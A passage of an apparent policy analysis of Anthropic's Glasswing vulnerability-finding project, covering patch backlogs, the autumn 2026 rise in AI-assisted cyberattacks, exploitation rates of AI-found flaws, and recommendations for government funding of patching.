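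These figures are too hopeful for open-source software, because they hold only if maintainers start work on each flaw as soon as they hear of it. In mid-June Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. By November there were about 3,500 more reports but only about 530 more patches. At that pace, maintainers would need over three years to deal with the reports they already had. Many of those reports are minor or mistaken, so the serious flaws could be fixed sooner if someone sorted the reports first.

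The period Anthropic forecast began on 2 December. Two months earlier, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### The rise in attacks since September

Attacks using AI increased sharply in the autumn. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose at least eightfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure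 around the world since at least October.

These reports are strong evidence that attackers now have useful AI, but they don't show that attackers have matched Mythos. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. The Japanese figures count breaches, many of which officials only suspect involved AI, and one attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports.

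The attacks don't show that Glasswing failed. VulnCheck has found attacks on only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, put the rate for AI-discovered flaws in general at a similarly low 1%. The low number doesn't prove that Glasswing succeeded either, because attackers may have found older flaws easier to use, or they may be using some flaws unnoticed. A better test would compare break-ins at organisations that patched early with those at similar organisations that patched late.

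Restricting a dangerous model is worth doing when defenders can use the time, but Glasswing put too little of its effort into the slow work of getting flaws fixed. Anthropic initially offered free use of its model worth 25 times the cash it gave to open-source groups. Operation Warp Speed made a similar mistake by spending heavily on vaccines and little on the clinics that had to give them. The next time a developer holds back a model because it is good at hacking, governments should immediately pay for people to check vulnerability reports, help maintainers, and install patches in hospitals and utilities. They should judge the effort by how many exposed systems it protects, and plan from the start for those that nobody will patch.
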